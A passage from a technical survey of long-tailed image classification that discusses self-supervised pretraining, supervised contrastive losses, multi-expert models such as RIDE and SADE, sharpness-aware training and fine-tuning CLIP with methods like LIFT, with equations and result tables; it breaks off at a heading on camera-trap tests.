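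In *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Improving Class-Imbalanced Learning*, Yang and Xu (2020) pretrained networks in this way on the long-tailed images alone, then trained them with labels as usual. They motivated the method with a theoretical example of two classes in $d$ dimensions, both centred at zero. The rare class has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and the common class has variance $\beta\sigma^2$, with $\beta>3$, so the classes differ only in how far their points lie from the centre. A flat boundary separates such classes badly, and they proved that a linear classifier with a non-negative intercept has an error of at least 1/4 on the raw data.

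They then assume that self-supervision provides the feature $Z = k_1\lVert x\rVert^2 + k_2$, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ positive. A threshold halfway between the two class means of $Z$ gives an error that shrinks exponentially with $d$. The chance that an unlucky training sample breaks this guarantee is no more than

$$2\left(e^{-d\delta^2 N_+/8} + e^{-d\delta^2 N_-/8}\right)$$

$N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of rare and common training examples, and $\delta$ is a tolerance that also appears in the error bound. With $d=1{,}000$, $\beta=4$, $\delta=0.1$ and five rare examples, the error is below 0.001% with a probability above 99%. The result depends on the number of examples in each class, and the imbalance factor itself does not appear in it.

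The example assumes that self-supervision finds the right feature, even from imbalanced data. The lower bound of 1/4 also depends on the restriction on the intercept. If the rare class made up 1% of the data, always predicting the common class would give an error of only 1%.

On the large benchmarks, Yang and Xu pretrained with MoCo, a contrastive method that trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of one image and different features to other images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

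| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | With pretraining | Classifier retraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT, ResNet-10 | 34.8 | 35.9 | 41.8 | 43.2 |
| ImageNet-LT, ResNet-50 | 38.4 | 45.6 | 47.3 | 51.3 |
| iNaturalist 2018, ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 64.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 |

The 7.2-point gain for ordinary training of a ResNet-50 is partly due to a weak baseline, since Kang and colleagues reported 41.6% for the same network. The 4.0-point gain with classifier retraining is more reliable evidence that pretraining improved the features. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, rotation pretraining raised the accuracy of LDAM with deferred reweighting from 42.0% to 43.4%. MoCo helped less than rotation on the CIFAR sets, possibly because it needs many images to compare.

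On ImageNet-LT, the pretrained models received the baseline's 90 epochs in addition to pretraining, and no baseline received as much training in total. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, going from 90 to 180 epochs raised the accuracy of ordinary training with adjusted logits by 3.9 points, about as much as pretraining added to classifier retraining. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain from pretraining would remain at equal training time.

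Jiang, Chen and colleagues found in *Self-Damaging Contrastive Learning* (2021) that contrastive pretraining on long-tailed, unlabelled images still favours the common classes. In the same year, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues found that imbalance harms self-supervised features less than supervised ones.

Imbalance also matters when unlabelled images are used as extra training data. Yang and Xu used a classifier to label new images for CIFAR-10-LT, five times as many as in the original set, and then trained on both sets. When the original set had an imbalance factor of 100, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 82.5% if the new images were balanced and to 79.9% if they had an imbalance factor of 200. In a test with irrelevant images mixed in, the new images helped only when at least about 60% of them belonged to CIFAR-10 classes.

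### Supervised contrastive loss

Contrastive learning can also use labels. The supervised contrastive loss pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes apart those of different classes. For image $i$ of class $y$ in a batch, it is

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{B_y-1}\sum_{\substack{j\in\mathcal{B}_y\\ j\neq i}}\log\frac{\exp(h_i^\top h_j/T)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(h_i^\top h_k/T)}$$

where $\mathcal{B}_y$ is the set of the batch's $B_y$ images from class $y$, each $h$ is a feature vector of length 1, and $T$ is a temperature that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The numerator rewards similarity to images of the same class. The denominator penalises similarity to everything in the batch.

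Large classes dominate both the denominator and the total loss. The denominator has one term per image, so a class with 40 images in the batch contributes 20 times as much to it as an equally similar class with two. The total loss averages $\ell_i$ over all images, which gives large classes further weight.

Batches also miss most tail classes. In CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, a batch of 256 images contains on average 12 from the largest class and 0.12 from the smallest. *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies the resulting need for large batches as the central difficulty of the approach.

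Researchers have corrected different parts of the loss:

- **KCL** (K-positive contrastive learning, 2021) compares every image with the same number of images from its own class. *Continuous Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Recognition* (2024) points out that it leaves the denominator unchanged, so head classes still do most of the pushing.
- **PaCo** (parametric contrastive learning, 2021) adds a learnable centre for each class to the comparisons, so every class is present in every batch. It also applies logit adjustment to these centres, according to *Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels*.
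- **BCL** (balanced contrastive learning, 2022) adds class centres too, and averages the terms of each class in the denominator before summing over classes. It trains the final classifier with the logit-adjusted loss at the same time.
- **ProCo**, Du and colleagues' method, replaces the comparison images with a statistical model of each class's features, a von Mises–Fisher distribution, as *BCE3S* (2025) explains. This distribution is a counterpart of the bell curve on the surface of a sphere.

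BCL's denominator is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{C}\frac{1}{B_k}\sum_{m\in\mathcal{B}_k}\exp(h_i^\top h_m/T)$$

with image $i$ itself left out of its own class's average. The developers of BCL had argued that this loss is lowest when the class centres form the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse. Jeong, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data*, proved that it is not. If all features of a class sit at one centre $c_y$ and $T=1$, the total loss is

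$$\sum_{y}\frac{B_y}{B}\log\Big(1+e^{-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\exp(c_y^\top c_k)\Big)$$

where $B$ is the batch size. The logarithm treats all classes alike, but the factor $B_y/B$ does not. Suppose three classes make up 90%, 5% and 5% of a batch. With the centres 120 degrees apart, the loss is 0.369. Moving the two small classes to within 90 degrees of each other, with the large class 135 degrees from both, lowers it to 0.322. The large class gains room and the small ones become harder to tell apart, as with the weight vectors of minority classes under cross-entropy.

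Jeong and colleagues average the losses within each class and then across classes, and they proved that the symmetric arrangement is optimal for this version of the loss. When they trained on three ImageNet classes with sizes in the ratio 1000:10:1, only this version produced the symmetric arrangement. Averaging this way amounts to weighting each image by the inverse of its class frequency, and such weighting often lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT with cross-entropy.

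*VICAL*, by Zhu and colleagues, reports scores of 51.9%, 52.0% and 52.8% for BCL, PaCo and ProCo on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, and 57.1%, 57.2% and 58.0% on ImageNet-LT. LDAM with deferred reweighting scores 42.0% and 45.8%, but it was trained without the strong augmentation used for the three contrastive methods. With strong augmentation, the same 32-layer network reached 50.6% on CIFAR-100-LT after 200 epochs of Balanced Softmax alone. This suggests that the contrastive loss accounts for only one to two points of the ten-point lead over LDAM on that dataset, though the estimate is rough because the training settings still differ in other ways.

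### Several experts in one network

A multi-expert model averages the predictions of several classifiers, called experts. *Long-tailed Recognition by Routing Diverse Distribution-Aware Experts* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known version, RIDE.

Their argument starts from an experiment with 20 random long-tailed samples of CIFAR-100, each with an imbalance factor of 100. They trained one network on each sample and took the most common of the 20 predictions for each test image as the main prediction. Bias is the share of test images for which the main prediction is wrong. Variance is the average share of networks that disagree with it. If 12 networks recognise a cat and 8 do not, that image has a bias of 0 and a variance of 0.4. Bias and variance do not add up to the error rate, because a network that disagrees with a wrong main prediction may be right.

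| Method | Accuracy (%) | Bias, all | Variance, all | Bias, Few | Variance, Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.6 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Classifier retraining | 36.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| LDAM | 34.4 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| RIDE with LDAM | 40.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

Classifier retraining and LDAM lowered bias on rare classes but raised variance, meaning that predictions depended more on which images were in the training sample. RIDE, which averages the predictions of several experts, lowered both. Averaging reduces variance because the experts' errors partly cancel.

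The experts share the early layers. Each has its own later layers, with about a quarter fewer channels to save computation and limit overfitting. Each expert also has its own classification loss. When the loss applied only to the averaged logits, the experts became too similar. A further term rewards disagreement. For expert $i$ of $n$, it is

$$-\frac{\lambda}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} D_{\text{KL}}\left(p^{(i)}\,\Vert\,p^{(j)}\right)$$

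where $p^{(i)}$ is that expert's vector of predicted probabilities and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Before computing these probabilities, RIDE divides each logit by a temperature that is lower for smaller classes, which makes the term more sensitive to differences on rare classes.

In a second stage, RIDE trains a small router that determines after each expert whether to run another. Its training target is "yes" when the current expert is wrong and a later one is right. On CIFAR-100-LT, more than half of the test images from the Many classes used only one expert, while over 76% of those from the Few classes used at least two.

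The next table adds the parts one at a time on CIFAR-100-LT. Computation is for classifying a test image, relative to the single network.

| Model | Computation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LDAM with deferred reweighting | 1.0 | 42.0 |
| Two experts | 1.1 | 44.7 |
| Four experts | 1.8 | 46.3 |
| Four experts, individual losses | 1.8 | 47.8 |
| … and diversity term | 1.8 | 48.7 |
| … and distillation from six experts | 1.8 | 49.3 |
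| … and router | 1.3 | 49.1 |

On ImageNet-LT with ResNeXt-50, RIDE reached 55.9% accuracy with two experts and 56.8% with four, using 0.9 and 1.2 times the computation of a single network. However, the router doesn't reduce computation during training, and distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, requires training a six-expert model first.

RIDE's gains hold up fairly well in closer comparisons. Wang and colleagues compared RIDE with LDAM on ImageNet-LT without distillation, with both based on a small Swin Transformer (a type of vision transformer). Two experts raised accuracy from 50.6% to 53.6% with 0.8 times the computation. In a network about twice the size, the gain was 6.8 points at nearly equal computation. However, they used stronger weight decay for RIDE, which may account for part of both gains.

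### Whether the experts need to disagree

The diversity term added only 0.9 points in RIDE's own test, and Zhu and colleagues question whether forcing experts to disagree helps. They trained three experts with logit adjustments of strength $1-\lambda$, 1 and $1+\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ made the experts' predictions less alike but did not improve their combined accuracy. In a repeat of the bias and variance experiment, $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=2$ both gave 49.9% accuracy, a bias of 0.42 and a variance of 0.35.

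They also tested a penalty similar to RIDE's diversity term, but theirs compared each expert with the average prediction. Rewarding disagreement lowered accuracy, mostly because the individual experts got worse, while rewarding agreement raised it. Their setup differs from RIDE's, which uses class-dependent temperatures and was tested with LDAM.

Using multiple experts still raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT, from 50.6% with a single expert to 55.6%, when both models used Balanced Softmax and strong augmentation. The multi-expert model had more parameters and trained for 250 epochs instead of 200, so the five-point difference overstates the benefit at equal model size and training length. When Zhu and colleagues matched total training computation, their own method, which rewards consistent predictions, scored 59.1%, compared with 57.1% for MDCS, an earlier method that encourages diverse experts.

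### Weighting experts when class frequencies are unknown

Using different experts is more clearly useful when the test set may not be balanced. SADE, from *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition* (2021), trains three experts on shared early layers. The first uses ordinary cross-entropy and suits test data with the same class frequencies as the training data. The second uses an additive logit adjustment for balanced data, as De Alvis and Seneviratne describe. The third uses a stronger correction for data in which the frequency ranking of the classes is reversed.

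SADE then uses the unlabelled test images to learn how much weight to give each expert. It favours weights that keep the combined prediction most stable between two altered versions of the same image, since an expert should give more stable predictions on the classes it handles well. Unlike LADE, SADE does not need to know the test class frequencies, but it does need a collection of test images before it can adapt.

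The table shows Zhu and colleagues' accuracy results, in per cent, on versions of the ImageNet-LT test set. Two of these versions are uneven, each with an imbalance factor of 50.

| Method | Mostly head-class images | Balanced | Mostly tail-class images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 67.6 | 56.3 | 44.0 |
| SADE, without adaptation | 65.5 | 58.8 | 49.8 |
| SADE, with learned weights | 69.4 | 58.8 | 53.1 |
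| LADE, given the true frequencies | 65.8 | 52.3 | 49.2 |

Learning the weights gained 3.9 points on the set with mostly head-class images and 3.3 on the set with mostly tail-class images, without reducing performance on balanced data. Knowing the class frequencies helps more. BalPoE, another model whose experts have different logit adjustments, gained 4.9 and 6.1 points when given those frequencies.

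### Sharpness-aware training

Two networks can have the same training loss and react differently to small changes in their weights. At a sharp minimum, a slight change raises the loss steeply; at a flat one it hardly matters. Flat minima often go with better accuracy on new images. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for them by minimising the highest loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights $\theta$:

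$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon\approx\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert}$$

Each step computes the gradient, moves the weights uphill by $\epsilon$, computes the gradient again there, and applies this second gradient to the original weights. That roughly doubles the computation.

In long-tailed data, head classes dominate $\nabla L$, so the uphill move mainly tests how sharp the loss is for those classes. *Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that after training with BCL, the loss surface was sharper for tail classes than for head classes. Tail-class features were best around epoch 120 of 200 and deteriorated afterwards.

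For each class, the method stores the weights that gave the best features, then sorts the classes into a few groups with similar stored weights (four on CIFAR). It computes an uphill direction for each group after subtracting the component along the overall gradient. It also penalizes moving weights that matter to the other groups away from those groups' stored values.

On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, the full method raised BCL's accuracy from 51.9% to 53.2% overall and from 32.9% to 34.9% on Few classes. The penalty alone gave 52.4% and the grouped directions alone 52.7%. Replacing the grouped directions with standard SAM gave 52.1%, so how the direction is chosen seems to matter more than flatness in general. On larger datasets with a ResNet-50, the method scored 57.9% on ImageNet-LT and 74.4% on iNaturalist 2018, compared with BCL's 56.0% and 71.8%.

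The method took 1.67 hours to train on CIFAR, compared with 1.05 for BCL and 0.52 for ordinary training. Chen and colleagues did not give BCL the extra 59% of training time, so the 1.3-point gain is an upper estimate of the gain at equal training time. Adding the method to ordinary cross-entropy raised overall accuracy from 38.4% to 42.8%, but accuracy on Few classes only from 9.1% to 9.7%. As with weight decay, rare classes benefited little while the final classifier was still biased towards head classes.

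### Tuning the ordinary training recipe

Many published studies compare a new method trained with a modern recipe against old baselines. In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) instead tuned the recipe first and then trained every method with it.

Settings that suit balanced data often did badly under imbalance. Batch size had little effect on balanced CIFAR-100, but small batches were clearly better on highly imbalanced versions, even though many of those batches contained no rare-class images. Accuracy on rare classes peaked in networks with about 20 million parameters and fell in larger ones, while accuracy on balanced data kept rising with network size. Across many network designs, accuracy on balanced CIFAR-100 was almost unrelated to accuracy at an imbalance factor of 1,000 (correlation 0.14).

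The common recipe combined small batches, random image changes, CutMix, label smoothing and a running average of the weights. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues then tested three additions. SAM-A is a version of SAM with larger uphill steps for rare classes, Joint-SSL adds a self-supervised loss during ordinary training, and the third addition is stronger label smoothing for rare classes. MiSLAS instead smooths labels more for head classes, so it is unsettled which classes should get stronger smoothing.

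The table gives scores as percentages. The CIFAR sets have an imbalance factor of 100, and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, has a factor of 10.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet (Swin) | Melanoma images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9 | 47.7 | 53.4 | 95.1 |
| Reweighting | 81.8 | 42.1 | 52.8 | 94.7 |
| LDAM with deferred reweighting | 84.9 | 47.2 | 54.2 | 95.2 |
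| MiSLAS | 85.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 | 95.4 |
| SAM-A | 85.4 | 47.1 | 54.7 | – |
| Joint-SSL | 85.2 | 47.0 | 54.3 | 95.7 |
| All three additions | 85.9 | 48.0 | 54.8 | 96.2 |

On the CIFAR sets, ordinary training came within about 0.2 points of the specialised methods or beat them. Neither self-supervision nor SAM-A alone helped on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet and the melanoma images, the three additions together improved on ordinary training by 1.4 and 1.1 points, respectively. Across methods, results on CIFAR-10 had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.19 with those on melanoma, eye-disease and satellite images.

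The high CIFAR scores are due partly to tuning and partly to a network much larger than the usual 32-layer one. Some of the small differences are also doubtful. Ordinary training scored 84.2% on CIFAR-10 at an imbalance factor of 50, slightly less than at 100, even though a factor of 50 is milder and should make the task easier.

The main comparison leaves out ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist, and it has no logit adjustment, contrastive losses or multi-expert models. Ordinary training did less well in another matched comparison, Zhu and colleagues' tests on a small vision transformer, described in the section on augmentation. All methods shared one recipe and trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT. Balanced Meta-Softmax beat ordinary training by 9.3 points on CIFAR-100-LT (50.7% against 41.4%), a slightly larger gain than on ImageNet-LT. The two-branch network BBN scored 52.8%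 on ImageNet-LT, 1.8 points below Balanced Meta-Softmax, so adding a second branch worked less well there than correcting the logits.

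## Fine-tuning large pretrained models

Fine-tuning starts from a network already trained on a much larger collection and adjusts it to the long-tailed data, whereas with most of the methods so far, a network learns a tail class from the few images of it in the benchmark. The usual starting point is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the web.

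### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length. During training, CLIP receives a batch of images with their captions and learns to make each image's vector more similar to its own caption's vector than to those of the other captions in the batch.

To classify an image, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". The text encoder turns each text into a vector $t_y$, and CLIP predicts the class with the highest cosine similarity to the image vector $f$:

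$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{f^\top t_y}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert t_y\rVert}$$

The text vectors serve as the final classifier's weight vectors, but come from class names rather than training images. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. The similarities usually differ by only a few hundredths, so CLIP multiplies them by about 100 before the softmax. Similarities of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.22 then become probabilities of 95%, 5% and 0.03%.

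Class sizes in the benchmark do not affect these text vectors. According to *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, zero-shot CLIP scored 69.2% on the Many classes of ImageNet-LT, 67.6% on Medium and 67.7% on Few. On Places-LT it did best on the Few classes. Classes are rare in both benchmarks only because the makers removed images, and a class with five images in ImageNet-LT may have thousands on the web. Accuracy on Few classes is therefore a poor measure of how well a model that starts from CLIP learns from few images.

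iNaturalist 2018 is a harder test in this respect because its tail is natural. A species that naturalists seldom photograph is probably rare on the web too. Zero-shot CLIP identifies the kingdom and phylum of these organisms well but does poorly on the species.

### Why training every layer harms rare classes

The same paper compared several ways of adapting CLIP's image encoder, all using a loss with logit adjustment. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row is LIFT (lightweight fine-tuning), the paper's proposed method.

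| What is trained | ImageNet-LT: Many | Medium | Few | All | Places-LT: Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot) | 69.2 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 68.3 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 45.9 | 40.2 |
| Final classifier only | 77.6 | 73.7 | 68.0 | 74.4 | 49.1 | 50.3 | 48.2 | 49.4 |
| All layers | 82.2 | 73.9 | 53.8 | 74.4 | 51.6 | 48.5 | 36.2 | 47.2 |
| Small modules and classifier | 81.3 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 78.3 | 51.7 | 53.1 | 50.9 | 52.2 |

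Fine-tuning all layers gave the highest accuracy on the Many classes of ImageNet-LT, but on the Few classes it scored 13.9 points lower than CLIP without fine-tuning. The loss already corrected for the label prior, so a bias toward frequent classes in the final classifier is an unlikely cause.

The paper attributes the loss of accuracy to the features, based on how similar each image's features were to the mean for its class. After full fine-tuning, the distribution of this similarity differed clearly between training and test images of tail classes. This is the feature deviation described earlier, here occurring in a pretrained network. With small modules, the two distributions stayed close, and the features of different classes still became almost as distinct as with full fine-tuning.

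Logit adjustment cannot repair such a mismatch. It assumes that the ratio

$$\zeta_y = \frac{P_{\text{train}}(\Phi(x)\mid y)}{P_{\text{test}}(\Phi(x)\mid y)}$$

equals 1 for every class. When full fine-tuning makes the training features of a tail class unlike its test features, the logits contain an additional error of $\log\zeta_y$. This error differs from image to image, and class counts give no information about it. Estimating it directly would take more tail images than the benchmark has.

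### What the small modules do

LIFT uses ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 blocks and patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It freezes all the original weights and adds a small module called AdaptFormer to each block. Peng, Zhang and Cheung (2025), in *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition*, write the module's output for a patch vector $h$ as

$$s\cdot\text{ReLU}\big(\text{LN}(h)\,W_{\text{down}}\big)\,W_{\text{up}}$$

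LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector. On ImageNet-LT, $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the vector's 768 numbers to 32, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands them back to 768. The block multiplies the result by a learned scale $s$ and adds it to its ordinary output. The 12 modules together have 0.62 million parameters, less than 1% of the encoder's 86 million. The final classifier adds about 0.77 million more.

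The exact design of the modules matters little. LIFT still reached 77.8% accuracy on ImageNet-LT when it trained a small, arbitrary selection of CLIP's own weights instead of the modules. Training between 0.1% and 2% of the weights worked best, and training a larger share tended to reduce accuracy even with a separately tuned learning rate. A module's position has a modest effect. *Meta-Learning Hyperparameters for Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average accuracies of 70.4% and 70.5% for two positions in the transformer's feed-forward layers, compared with 67.9% to 70.1% for three positions in its attention layers.

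LIFT's other parts contribute more on rare classes. The next table shows the effect of adding them one at a time on ImageNet-LT, starting from a new classifier on CLIP's frozen features.

| Version | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier, cross-entropy | 82.6 | 56.7 | 13.8 | 60.9 |
| … and small modules | 84.7 | 66.3 | 33.7 | 68.9 |
| … and logit adjustment in the loss | 79.7 | 74.7 | 61.7 | 74.9 |
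| … and a classifier that starts from the text vectors | 80.2 | 76.1 | 71.5 | 77.0 |
| … and an average over five crops | 81.3 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 78.3 |

The first row shows that good features do not remove the final classifier's bias. Ordinary training on CLIP's features scored more than 50 points below CLIP's own text vectors on Few classes. Starting the classifier from those text vectors gained another 9.8 points on Few classes even after logit adjustment, because a class name supplies information that five images do not. The last step averages the predictions for five slightly different crops of each test image, because an object split between patches in one crop may be whole in another. This takes five passes through the network instead of one.

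### The best scores and the data behind them

The table compares the overall accuracy, in per cent, of recent methods with that of PaCo and LiVT, which don't use CLIP. LiVT is a 2023 method for training vision transformers on long-tailed data. All the methods use ViT-B/16 except PaCo, which uses ResNet-152 on Places-LT and ResNet-50 on the other datasets.

| Method | Outside data | ImageNet-LT | Places-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
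|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaCo (2021) | ImageNet, for Places-LT only | 57.0 | 41.2 | 73.2 |
| LiVT (2023) | ImageNet, for Places-LT only | 60.9 | 40.8 | 76.1 |
| LIFT (2024), five crops | CLIP's web images and captions | 78.3 | 52.2 | 80.4 |
| LIFT+ (2025), five crops | CLIP's web images and captions | 78.3 | 52.1 | 80.5 |
| LIFT+ (2025), five crops | ImageNet-21K | – | 49.0 | 82.1 |
| CUE (2026) | CLIP's data, and class relations from a language model | 77.4 | 51.7 | 79.6 |
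| PECEL with CAM distillation (2026) | CLIP's web images and captions | 78.8 | – | 81.2 |

Papers in this field often describe such methods as using no external data. That is true only of the fine-tuning stage.

The choice of pretraining data can matter more than the choice of method. *LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025) shortened LIFT's training to 5 epochs, or 15 on iNaturalist, with almost no change in accuracy. Replacing CLIP with a network trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger labelled version of ImageNet that includes many animals and plants, raised accuracy on iNaturalist by 1.6 points and lowered it on Places-LT by 3.1. The paper does not report this version on ImageNet-LT because the classes overlap. CIFAR-100-LT has a similar problem, since some of its classes also occur in ImageNet-21K. At an imbalance factor of 100, LIFT reached 89.1% on CIFAR-100-LT with ImageNet-21K pretraining and 80.3%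 with CLIP.

Wan and colleagues have the highest scores on ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist among the methods in the table that start from CLIP. They added their attention-map penalty to PECEL, a fine-tuning method with several experts. On ImageNet-LT, the combination scored 81.8% on Many, 77.5% on Medium and 74.6% on Few. The penalty accounts for only 0.5 points of the overall score on ImageNet-LT and 0.7 on iNaturalist. With ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch, their best results were 57.0% on ImageNet-LT and 73.5% on iNaturalist.

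Most of these comparisons change the network as well as the pretraining. Zhu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of pretraining by training the same small vision transformer from scratch and from pretrained weights. With ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-100-LT, pretraining raised accuracy on head classes from 68.2% to 90.5% and on tail classes from 15.2% to 50.5%, narrowing the gap between them from 53 points to 40.

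*CUE* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors that fine-tuning introduces. The researchers found that LIFT misclassified many CIFAR-100-LT images that zero-shot CLIP had classified correctly, especially in tail classes, and usually assigned them to a related class. They attribute these errors to training with a single label per image, which pushes the features of a leopard image away from "tiger" as strongly as from "bus", although CLIP had placed the two cats close together.

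CUE gives each image additional labels, which are the five wrong classes that CLIP ranks highest for it and the classes that a language model lists as similar to the correct one. Two extra losses treat each class as a separate yes-or-no decision and count these additional labels as correct too. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, this raised accuracy on Few classes from 74.3% to 82.0%. Replacing CLIP's choices with five random classes gave only 75.0%, so it matters that the added classes are related to the correct one. On the three larger benchmarks, CUE improved on LIFT by 0.2 to 0.5 points when both used a single crop. LIFT's higher scores in the table come from averaging over five crops.

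Peng and colleagues try to correct the mismatch between training and test features in the loss. They replace the class count $n_y$ in Balanced Softmax with

$$n_y\cdot\mu\,n_y^{\gamma}\cdot\frac{N}{C\,n_{\min}}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest class. The constants are the same for every class and cancel, which leaves $n_y^{1+\gamma}$. The new loss is thus the logit-adjusted loss with $\tau=1+\gamma$. It still shifts all logits of a class by one fixed amount, so it cannot follow a mismatch that varies between images. Their full method, which also feeds class descriptions into the image encoder's attention layers, reached 83.3% on CIFAR-100-LT, compared with 81.7% for LIFT. It trains about 7 million parameters there, and LIFT's modules have 0.1 million.

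### Fine species differences and scientific images

Pretraining helps much less on iNaturalist than on everyday objects and scenes. In *SciLT*, Chen and Su (2026) compared published scores and found that LIFT without the five crops beat the best of four methods trained without CLIP by 16 percentage points on ImageNet-LT (a relative gain of 26%) and 10 points on Places-LT (25%), but by only 3 points on iNaturalist (4%). On iNaturalist's Many classes, LIFT scored 72.4%, below LiVT's 78.9%. VICAL, a newer multi-expert method, scored 75.5% to 78.1% across iNaturalist's class groups, which narrows LIFT's advantage further.

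Chen and Su attribute the small gain to the fine distinctions between more than 8,000 species. They then tested images less like ordinary photographs: white blood cells under a microscope, skin lesions (the ISIC dataset) and chest X-rays (NIH-Chest). They compared CLIP's ViT-B/16, fine-tuned with AdaptFormer, against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The test sets keep their natural class proportions, so the table gives both overall accuracy and mean per-class accuracy, as percentages.

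| Loss and starting point | Blood cells: overall | Class mean | Skin lesions: overall | Class mean | Chest X-rays: overall | Class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, from scratch | 95.1 | 94.7 | 75.3 | 58.1 | 41.0 | 13.6 |
| Cross-entropy, from CLIP | 98.2 | 97.3 | 79.9 | 62.2 | 39.7 | 11.1 |
| Logit adjustment, from scratch | 93.8 | 95.8 | 66.5 | 65.9 | 22.2 | 24.6 |
| Logit adjustment, from CLIP | 97.6 | 98.2 | 71.1 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 20.8 |

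CLIP improved results on blood cells and skin lesions, although some of that gain may come from the larger network. On chest X-rays, the much smaller network did better than CLIP on both measures with either loss. CLIP fine-tuned with cross-entropy correctly classified none of the test images from the Few classes.

For chest X-rays, classifiers trained on features from CLIP's second-to-last layer did slightly better on Few classes than those trained on features from the last layer. Chen and Su's method, SciLT, therefore blends the features of the two layers. It trains one classifier on the blend with logit adjustment and another on the last layer with cross-entropy, then averages their logits. Compared with the logit-adjusted CLIP model in the table, SciLT raised overall accuracy on chest X-rays from 19.7% to 36.3% but lowered the class mean from 20.8% to 18.8%.

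Much of this trade-off comes from averaging the two classifiers. According to Chen and Su's analysis, an equal average removes only half of the log prior, and the remaining half favours common diseases. Overall accuracy was already 34.9% without the blended features. Blending raised the class mean from 15.1% to 18.8%, but the small network with logit adjustment still had the highest class mean.

### The tail in the pretraining data

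Web data is also long-tailed. Parashar and colleagues measured this in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024). They used a language model to list synonyms for each class name, then counted the captions containing any of them in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. Classes with fewer captions tended to have lower zero-shot accuracy. CLIP models with 60 to 80% overall accuracy on ImageNet scored below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake.

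Class names are part of the problem. Parashar and colleagues raised accuracy without any training by replacing each class's official name with its most frequent synonym in the pretraining captions. This could matter for species, because benchmarks often label them with scientific names that few captions contain. The researchers gained more by retrieving a small, balanced set of images from the pretraining data and training a linear classifier on it.

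Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how zero-shot performance on a concept varies with its frequency in the pretraining data, across 34 models and five pretraining datasets. They counted a concept only when it appeared in both the image and its caption. Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of this count. If ten times as many examples add 10 points, for instance, raising accuracy from 20% to 60% takes 10,000 times as many. The trend remained when they controlled for how similar the test images were to the pretraining images.

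In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024), Wen and colleagues compared CLIP's training with ordinary supervised training under controlled conditions and found that accuracy depended much less on class frequency with CLIP's method. They attribute this mainly to CLIP comparing each image only with the captions in the same batch. In ordinary training, a tail class's weight vector is pushed away from other classes' images far more often than it is pulled toward its own. In CLIP, a caption enters the loss only when its own image is also in the batch, so whenever it is pushed away from other images, it is also pulled toward its own.

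Wen and colleagues made supervised training less sensitive to class imbalance, as CLIP already was, by using only a random subset of the classes at each step. More descriptive captions, more data and a wider range of concepts also made CLIP less sensitive.

The three studies agree that web data is heavily imbalanced, and their main results are compatible because CLIP's training can weaken the effect of frequency without removing it. Their findings on the value of more data are harder to reconcile. If accuracy were exactly linear in the logarithm of frequency, ten times as much data for every concept would raise accuracy on common and rare concepts by the same number of points and leave the gap unchanged. However, Wen and colleagues found that scale reduces the dependence on frequency. Some of the difference may arise because common concepts already near 100% accuracy have little room to improve.

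Rare concepts also differ from common ones in ways other than frequency. The night snake, for example, is rare in captions and looks like several other snakes, so counts alone cannot show how much of the model's low accuracy on it comes from rarity.

### A camera-trap test at other sites

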